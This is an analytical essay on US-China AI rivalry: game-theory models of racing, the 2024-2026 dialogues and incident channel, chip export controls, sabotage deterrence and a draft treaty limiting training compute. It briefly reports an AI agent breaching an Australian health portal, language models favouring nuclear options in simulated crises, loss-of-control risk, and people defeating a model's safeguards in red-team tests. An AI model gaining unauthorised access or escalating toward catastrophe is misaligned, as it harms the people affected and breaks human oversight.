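The Chinese and American governments could each respond to fear of the other's AI by proposing mutual limits or by racing harder. Each government's choice depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, and researchers disagree about which model from game theory fits the two countries. Since November 2024 the governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear decisions, begun a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but none of these steps slows AI development in either country.

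### Which game the two countries are in

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks). Supporters of such a programme assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments are well informed and care most about survival.

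Katzke and Futerman then argue that racing would threaten survival in three ways. A rival that expected its nuclear deterrent to fail might attack before the project succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would endanger its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could end democracy at home. Governments that believed this would have the preferences of a Stag Hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

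This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about survival. A government that wants only to survive gains little by dominating its rival, so it has little reason to race alone. A more ambitious government might have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to have few ties to the wider economy. That might be true of a secret state programme, but in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence train their models in the same kind of data centres that serve their customers, which is why AI fits Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone so well.

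A model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, allows for more kinds of rivalry. According to an opinion article in The New Indian Express, it has four parameters: the gap in capability between the two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Depending on these, the players end up in one of four situations:

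| Situation | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Prefers a joint pause but fears exploitation | Prefers a joint pause but fears exploitation |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races to catch up |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

A simpler example shows how a player can move between them. Suppose the winner gains *A*, the loser loses *A*, and losing control of the AI costs each side *C*. The chance of losing control is 15% if one side races, a figure the Leuven model takes from a survey, and 20% if both do. If both race and keep control, each has an even chance of winning. Mutual restraint is worth 0, and the other expected payoffs are:

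- race alone: 0.85*A* − 0.15*C*
- hold back alone: −0.85*A* − 0.15*C*
- both race: −0.2*C*

A side does better by racing when *C* is less than about 5.7*A* if its rival holds back, or less than 17*A* if its rival races. A side that puts *C* between those two values has Stag Hunt preferences. Subversion occurs when the leader puts *C* above 17*A* and the follower puts it below 5.7*A*.

Suppose *C* is 100. If *A* is 10, each side will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If *A* is 20, each side races whatever the other does. A government that doubts whether the prize exists should use a smaller *A*, which makes restraint more attractive.

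The New Indian Express reports that in the Leuven model, Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its supply of chips is cut. The example suggests that this is because fewer chips lower the follower's chance of beating a leader that is also racing, but if the leader has stopped, the follower can still finish alone, though later. The delay may still be valuable if the leader uses it for safety research.

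A more pessimistic article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments will race even if they think catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the benefits. But a catastrophe is no less bad for a government because its rival suffers too. The argument works only if leaders consider defeat about as bad as extinction. Some may, but that claim needs evidence.

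### What the leaders have said

President Trump's statements suggest that he puts *A* very high. In November 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), using his administration's name for AI in general, short for "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep American labs at the frontier. A government that believes this may have Deadlock preferences, since it would feel safer winning a race than joining a pause.

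Trump has been less consistent about regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the regulations did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

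Xi has consistently asked for cooperation. In Shenzhen he called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is weak evidence that China has Stag Hunt preferences, because a follower that intended to race would also welcome anything that slowed the leader. China's latest five-year plan, quoted by the defence website War on the Rocks (2026), includes the instruction to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

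A government can also have different preferences on different questions. The United States and China may both want to win the AI race, but neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and their first agreement was on that issue.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, notes that the statement was brief and non-binding. It probably didn't need to be binding, because each government had good reason to keep humans in charge whatever the other did. This is close to what Oye calls Harmony, so the statement is little evidence of whether the two could agree on a limit that either would be tempted to break.

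The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software can still interpret warnings of an attack or suggest a response. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent said it would set out a "protocol", particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, during trade talks in New York. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

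| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This disagreement hardly matters, but a similar one over the word "incident", which neither account defines, could matter. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the hotline.

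VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects the channel to be used when, for example, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken an accident for an attack. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot share information it doesn't have. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

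Chinese commentary shortly after the September summit was more ambitious. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the November session define major risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to do so. Bessent described a more modest agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

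Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included either promise. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

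The officials' dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or agreed on anything, so the clearest known result of the November exchanges is Bessent's spoken account of a conversation between the two presidents.

### What confidence-building measures can do

War on the Rocks calls the dialogue and the incident channel *confidence-building measures*. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other or help them communicate, so that neither starts or escalates a conflict by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to reduce the risk of crises between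 their navies. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, whose work later grew to include cyber crises. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election.

An AI incident channel would not reduce the number of chips, just as the hotline did not reduce the number of missiles. A government could report every accident promptly while its companies trained the next model as fast as they liked. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself.

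Agreed channels mainly help with two of the problems Downs and colleagues identify, imperfect intelligence and differing interpretations of the same act. If a government suddenly stops using a channel, its rival also gets some warning that something has changed.

If the Leuven model is right that a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, detailed reports of American accidents, shared through the incident channel, might influence China more than a shortage of chips would. But Chinese officials would have to believe the reports, and they might suspect the United States of exaggerating the danger to slow China down. A report may also reveal how capable a model is, so the country that had the accident has a reason to leave out details.

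### Chip controls and bargaining

American export controls on AI chips deny China computing power. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get was the second-tier H200, which required a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the purpose of the controls is to deny China computing power, the United States should keep them whatever China does.

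If the export controls on chips are meant as leverage, the United States has to be willing to lift them in exchange for something. China has no reason to limit its training in return for chips that Washington will never sell. Offering to relax the controls if China limited training would be an attempt at voluntary exchange, whereas tightening them until China gave in would be coercion.

The China Focus essay questions whether the controls provide much leverage. It draws on William Norris, an expert on economic statecraft, who holds that economic pressure works when the target needs the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, cannot easily buy elsewhere, and can accept what is demanded. The essay argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Several American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and China could retaliate by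 restricting the supply of rare earth minerals, about 70% of which it controls. Chinese leaders were also never likely to accept permanent dependence on American technology, and the controls made them more determined to avoid it.

The United States could offer China access to American chips in exchange for a limit on training. China would gain from this exchange only if the chips were worth more to it than the training it gave up, so the offer becomes less attractive as Chinese chips improve. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, which suggests that this leverage is already shrinking. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so export controls may still work by denying China advanced chips.

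Export controls also make American talk of safety harder to believe. A week before the Shenzhen summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. The new restrictions came three days before the presidents met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government that has spent years under such controls may see an American proposal for joint limits as another way to keep China behind.

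Lifting the chip controls to win China's trust could make it harder for Washington to approve talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve them, and a smaller lead would presumably give him less. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggests discussing chips in meetings separate from the AI dialogue. That would probably make the AI talks friendlier, but it would also exclude one of the few things the United States could offer that China might accept in exchange for a limit.

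### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that could not trust its rival or bargain for restraint might threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that such threats could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if any state aggressively sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

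This is coercion in Downs and Rocke's sense, because the saboteur does not need its rival's voluntary cooperation. If the threat fails, the saboteur can try to stop the project by force. But the sabotage proposal does require each country to cooperate by leaving its own projects vulnerable, since a state that protected them completely would have no reason to fear sabotage. Rivals might reach an understanding to do this through tacit bargaining.

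The threat of sabotage may deter a country less than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that starts a nuclear war risks its own destruction, but one whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, each attempt costs 5, and sabotage stops nine attempts in ten. The expected benefit of an attempt is 10, twice its cost, so the government should keep trying.

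Rivals would also have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. From outside, it may look much like an ordinary training run, and if AI made research three times faster, six months of warning would shrink to two. A government might wait until it is too late, or act early and attack a harmless project. If there is a 1% chance each month that either side attacks a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack in five years is about 45%.

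Katzke and Futerman see the same vulnerability as a cause of war, since a government might gamble that a limited attack would not escalate, even against a nuclear power. The Lowy Institute article argues that deterrence fails because the first country to finish gains so much. Each side would then be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could act. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the researchers would keep what they have learned and a copy of the weights may survive elsewhere.

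Even a threat with these flaws could make inspections more attractive. A government that wants to avoid a mistaken attack has reason to show its rival that a large training run is harmless, provided it can do so without revealing where the project is vulnerable.

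## Proposed treaties to limit AI training

Inspectors checking that a training run is harmless need to know which runs they may see, what they may ask for and what happens if they find a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that tries to settle these questions in 15 articles. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing AI.

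The treaty's proponents concede that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that it could expose secrets, and that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign it. Many of the treaty's numbers are best guesses. Its proponents think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks, and a government would need to share much of that fear before it agreed.

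### Who would run it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would act only by consensus, and it would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and propose changes to the detailed rules, and each Council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

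Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants treaties limiting AI training partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce a treaty in the United States while the Communist Party ignored it. They also argue that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg has founded semiconductor companies.

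The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that their first fear is reasonable. Under the draft, however, both governments would run their own intelligence operations against violators, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned, so the treaty would not rely on trust. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other powers knew of these and lacked the will to punish them, so better inspections would not have helped.

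Their second point is harder to answer, because the leader does give up more under an equal limit. To accept one, an American government would have to value safety from both Chinese and American superintelligence more than its lead.

### How much training it would allow

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
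| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No oversight |

The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is one hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the first section's example and less than the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold. The draft would leave them in use, since nobody can recall published weights, but would stop developers from improving them much through further training.

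Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the compute limit low partly because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. A low limit also gives other countries time to respond if one country breaks it. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a day but would need 100 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

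Some past arms control treaties set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than 4,000 warheads.

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply this logic to AI, in a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good objection to limits on use, but the draft treaty limits all large training runs, whatever their purpose.

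However, the technical body could approve larger training runs for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe. Inspectors would then have to determine whether a "medical" model was really general-purpose, much as export officials had to determine why a researcher was sending an exploit abroad.

Events since 2025 have exposed a more serious gap in the draft, which concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. By November 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If governments froze training now, inspectors would also have to check whether finished models were doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expected this problem if governments waited, and warned that such monitoring would be more invasive and might be impossible.

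### Finding and registering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, move the chips to declared sites and submit a register of them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Companies could keep their data centres and still own their chips, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely.

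Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Running efficiently, the chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

The obvious way to cheat is to combine many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a week, if the connections between them were fast enough. The draft treaty therefore treats chips that work together as one group wherever they are, and bans research into training across scattered sites.

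Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The agencies would rely on sales records, interviews with data centre technicians, and whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum. New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. But China is developing its own supply chain.

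Dodge and Hochberg point to gaps in today's chip controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. But they want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". That policy also requires officials to know where chips are, and it gives China no reason to help locate them.

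### A rule requiring notice of large training runs

An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement much milder than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance. Either country could still train models as large as it liked. National laws would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep records that they could not alter without leaving traces. A joint office would compare reports drawn from those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access if it found discrepancies.

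Each kind of evidence answers a different question, and each gives something away:

| Evidence | What it could show | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Whether a site is busy enough for a large run | How much computing the country could mobilise, and how quickly |
| Chip records | How many chips a site has, how they are connected and how hard they are working | Which sites do national security work, and how often equipment fails |
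| Cryptographic reports | That a run matched its declaration, without revealing the method | Over many reports, how often a laboratory runs experiments |

Monitoring power use alone would not be enough to detect training, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones. If the two countries set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a site with 29,000 chips could pass it in a day of training and then go back to serving customers, with little change in its electricity use.

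Chip records could show whether a site is training models or only running finished ones, because training with the methods of 2025 requires much faster connections between chips. The technical body in the treaty by Scher and colleagues could use this fact more directly by requiring slow cables at sites whose operators claim only to run finished models. An inspector could then check the cables without reading anything on the chips, much as the missile sensor of the 1980s identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

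Cryptographic reports are, in principle, the most attractive kind of evidence. The chip would produce a mathematical proof of how much computing a run used, and the inspector would check it without seeing the data or the code. War on the Rocks cautions that nobody knows whether such a system would withstand a determined government. It proposes that the inspected country be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Even so, a rival could store years of harmless-looking reports, combine them with satellite images and hiring records, and later analyse them with better AI.

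Scher and colleagues propose much more disclosure. A developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data for every run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Inspectors could not take any of this material away, but they could remember what they saw. The developer would have fewer secrets to lose, however, because these runs could use only techniques from an approved list.

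The notice rule would give each government time to respond to the other's progress without slowing anyone down. Both might want this if they expect a long competition in which small leads don't last. But a government that expects one lead to decide the outcome would not want to warn its rival. If President Trump means it when he says that whoever wins at AI wins, the United States would have little reason to declare its training runs while it was ahead.

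### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about how to conduct inspections and about the treaty's wording. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations, and Moscow also had to consider how much the inspectors might spy.

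Suppose, hypothetically, that instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors a year and that ten of them are secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen tremor sites would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits would have a 53% chance. If better instruments cut the ambiguous tremors to 20, with the ten tests still among them, three visits would have an 89% chance. In this example, better instruments would have helped more than the four extra visits that the two sides were arguing about.

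The negotiators did not find a compromise. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons.

Governments might likewise narrow an AI agreement to training at the largest data centres, which satellites can find, and leave out small sites and research on algorithms. Such a limit would still slow the developers that depend on large sites, but they would shift their effort towards whatever the treaty left out, as the superpowers did when they went on testing nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 test ban.

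Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, far more than either side proposed in 1963. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, just as the Soviet Union could block action on biological weapons in the Security Council. A refusal would look suspicious, but a government can always say that it is protecting military secrets. If inspections went ahead unless both governments objected, neither could block one on its own, but both might be less willing to sign.

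### Restrictions on research

If developers found ways to train strong models with much less computing, the compute limits would stop working. The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Countries could not fund, publish or teach whatever the technical body prohibited. Work on AI for a single application, such as drug discovery, could continue.

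Scher and colleagues think monitors could keep track of the most important people in frontier AI development. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to that work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow their job changes and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The draft also draws on a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, which suggests paying researchers as well as monitoring them.

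The draft's restrictions on AI research would be the hardest part to enforce. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers may be enough to develop an important idea. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies might miss a project that small. The American legal precedent is also uncertain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows this.

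Critics may also object that registering computers and questioning scientists gives a state the tools of authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence is fairly close and that somebody could control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance powers are the more immediate danger. Congress could limit those powers by law, but Chinese researchers would have no similar protection.

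### Countries outside the treaty

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty without special permission, which the technical body would normally refuse. Countries that joined could buy chips and run them under supervision. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Taiwan has not signed that treaty but says it is bound by its principles and admits inspectors, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

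The same rule would require Washington to give up most of its controls on selling AI chips to China, because chip sales between members would normally go ahead. The United States could still block sales of chipmaking machines, which need the Council's consensus. Under the draft, Washington would thus trade technology for restraint on a larger scale than it has so far been willing to discuss.

Whether such a trade can work depends partly on how far behind the follower is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and that the leader offers technology that would benefit the follower by 20 but leave the leader 5 worse off. Suppose also that if the follower accepted the technology and then raced anyway, it would lose further access but raise its chance of winning by five percentage points.

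| Follower's chance of winning without help | Does the leader gain by offering? | Does the follower keep its word? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No, the risk removed is worth only 2 | Yes, since racing is worth 7 |
| 10% | Yes, the risk removed is worth 10 | Yes, since racing is worth 15 |
| 30% | Yes, if the follower would keep its word | No, since racing is worth 35 |

The bargain works only when the follower's chance of winning is between 5% and 15%. Below that range, the leader gains too little from a deal to offer one, and above it, the follower would rather race. A leader that fears losing control of its own AI would offer more, because the deal would also let it slow down. Inspections that caught cheating early would keep a closer follower from breaking the deal. Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so offering technology alone would probably not be enough to secure China's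 restraint.

Dodge and Hochberg expect shared technology to end up in weapons. Under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, the United States helped other countries develop civilian nuclear power, and some of the technology and trained people went into weapons programmes. Chips under continuous inspection are safer to share than technical training, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while scientists keep what they have learned. The danger is that a country might join the treaty, buy a large stock of chips and then expel the inspectors.

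Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States deny China technology and advance "as quickly as possible". The estimates they cite suggest that the West's hold over key parts of the supply chain will weaken over five to ten years, so their policy might extend the American lead for some years. They write that models are developing "a mind of their own", but they do not explain how the United States would keep control of the AI it built in that time.

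Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing carries three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the technology whoever wins. They do not think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first, so an American sprint might push it to compete. They want Washington to put safety first, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Governments could start on this approach without a registry of every large group of chips, but it would not limit the size of the models they train.

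### Enforcement

A government that suspected another of a violation would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the offending project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacking member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. These rules would also apply to countries that had never signed.

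Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, China and the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. It seems unlikely that either would accept an air strike on its own territory because it had signed a promise to do so. The draft is more explicit than the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and might prevent some misunderstandings about what would trigger an attack, but an attack would still be dangerous.

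Force is therefore a plausible threat mainly against weaker states. Between the United States and China, the most credible penalty for resuming training is that the other side would resume too. But that penalty would come too late if the violator already had a decisive lead.

### Leaving the agreement and lifting the limits

Most arms treaties let a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The draft includes such a clause and requires 12 months' notice. Before leaving, a country would have to export or disable all its registered groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. A country that wanted to leave might keep its chips anyway, and the others would then have to decide whether to attack.

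In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that members be able to withdraw with only four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to complete. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to match the members and began to build a data centre, the members would need to be free to respond by the time it could be finished. Finke would not include a right of withdrawal if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

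Past treaties show how much these clauses can vary:

| Treaty | Term | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years | Japan gave notice, which ended it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Required extraordinary events | United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months | Later treaties replaced it |

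A long notice period for withdrawal discourages countries from leaving a treaty hastily, but it also gives a country more reason to cheat if it believes it cannot wait. Finke assumes that members could not shut down each other's chips, so a country that broke its word would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. On that assumption, an easier legal exit makes sense because a government that leaves openly at least warns the others.

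None of the treaties he surveyed defines when its purpose has been achieved. This omission matters more in a treaty on AI than in one on nuclear missiles, since most governments would want to resume AI development once it was safe. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for resuming, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision.

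Finke finds problems with such conditions for lifting the limits. A government may not want a council of experts to decide its policy. If a particular country were required to join the global project before the limits could be lifted, that country could keep them in force by staying out. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident.

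A safeguard can also easily pass a technical test before it is reliable. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore proposes that the limits begin at once but last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end, so a government that wanted to resume training would only have to refuse an extension. The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues have no end date. Either the United States or China could keep them in place by refusing to change them, and the other would have to give up its chips to leave legally.

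## How long a limit on training could last

The limits in the draft treaty have no end date, but a limit on training operations weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Each improvement lets a violator use fewer chips, which are easier to hide. A government that gives up a lead in exchange for such a limit needs to know how many years it would remain effective.

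### Better methods and scattered chips

OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, according to the statistician William Fithian in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The table below starts with a run that needs 100,000 chips today and shows how many chips could later train an equally capable model in the same time, if better methods reduce the computing needed at a steady rate.

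| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips after two years | Chips after four years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 11,111 | 1,235 | 8.0 |
| Sixfold | 2,778 | 77 | 4.9 |
| Sixtyfold | 28 | Less than one | 2.1 |

The last column uses 16 chips because the draft treaty would let people keep about that many H100s unregistered. The threefold and sixtyfold rates are the ends of the range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports from earlier studies of algorithmic progress, and sixfold is well inside it. Depending on the rate, it could take two to eight years before an unregistered group of chips could train a model that matches today's frontier.

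The draft treaty's thresholds would weaken sooner. At the threefold rate, in a little over four years a run of just under 10<sup>22</sup> operations, small enough to escape oversight, could match what a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> can achieve today. At the sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. The members could keep lowering the thresholds, but each reduction would bring more ordinary research under inspection.

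These rates come from a period when rich companies could test ideas on enormous clusters. A pause on frontier research would probably slow progress, because the benefits of some methods appear only in large runs and companies would spend less on methods they could not use. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, but if each threefold gain took twice as long, 16 chips would be enough after 16 years instead of eight.

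Barnett expects that governments would need to restrict some AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says only that this may be necessary, depending on how capable AI has become.

A limit on training also leaves developers free to get more out of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained below a threshold can reach frontier-level results if its owner uses more computing on each question. The model might reason for longer, for example, or produce many answers from which the owner picks the best. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a lot of this computing, only large sites could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those sites.

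Chips also spread. Smugglers leave no sales records, some countries may refuse to register their chips, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile them. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but a secret training run depends on the absolute number of chips outside them. If a country had hidden 5,000 chips, they would take 20 times as long as the 100,000 chips to do the same training today. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, then after 2.7 years the 5,000 chips could do it in the time the 100,000 take today, even if the country acquired no more.

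### The time left to answer a secret advance

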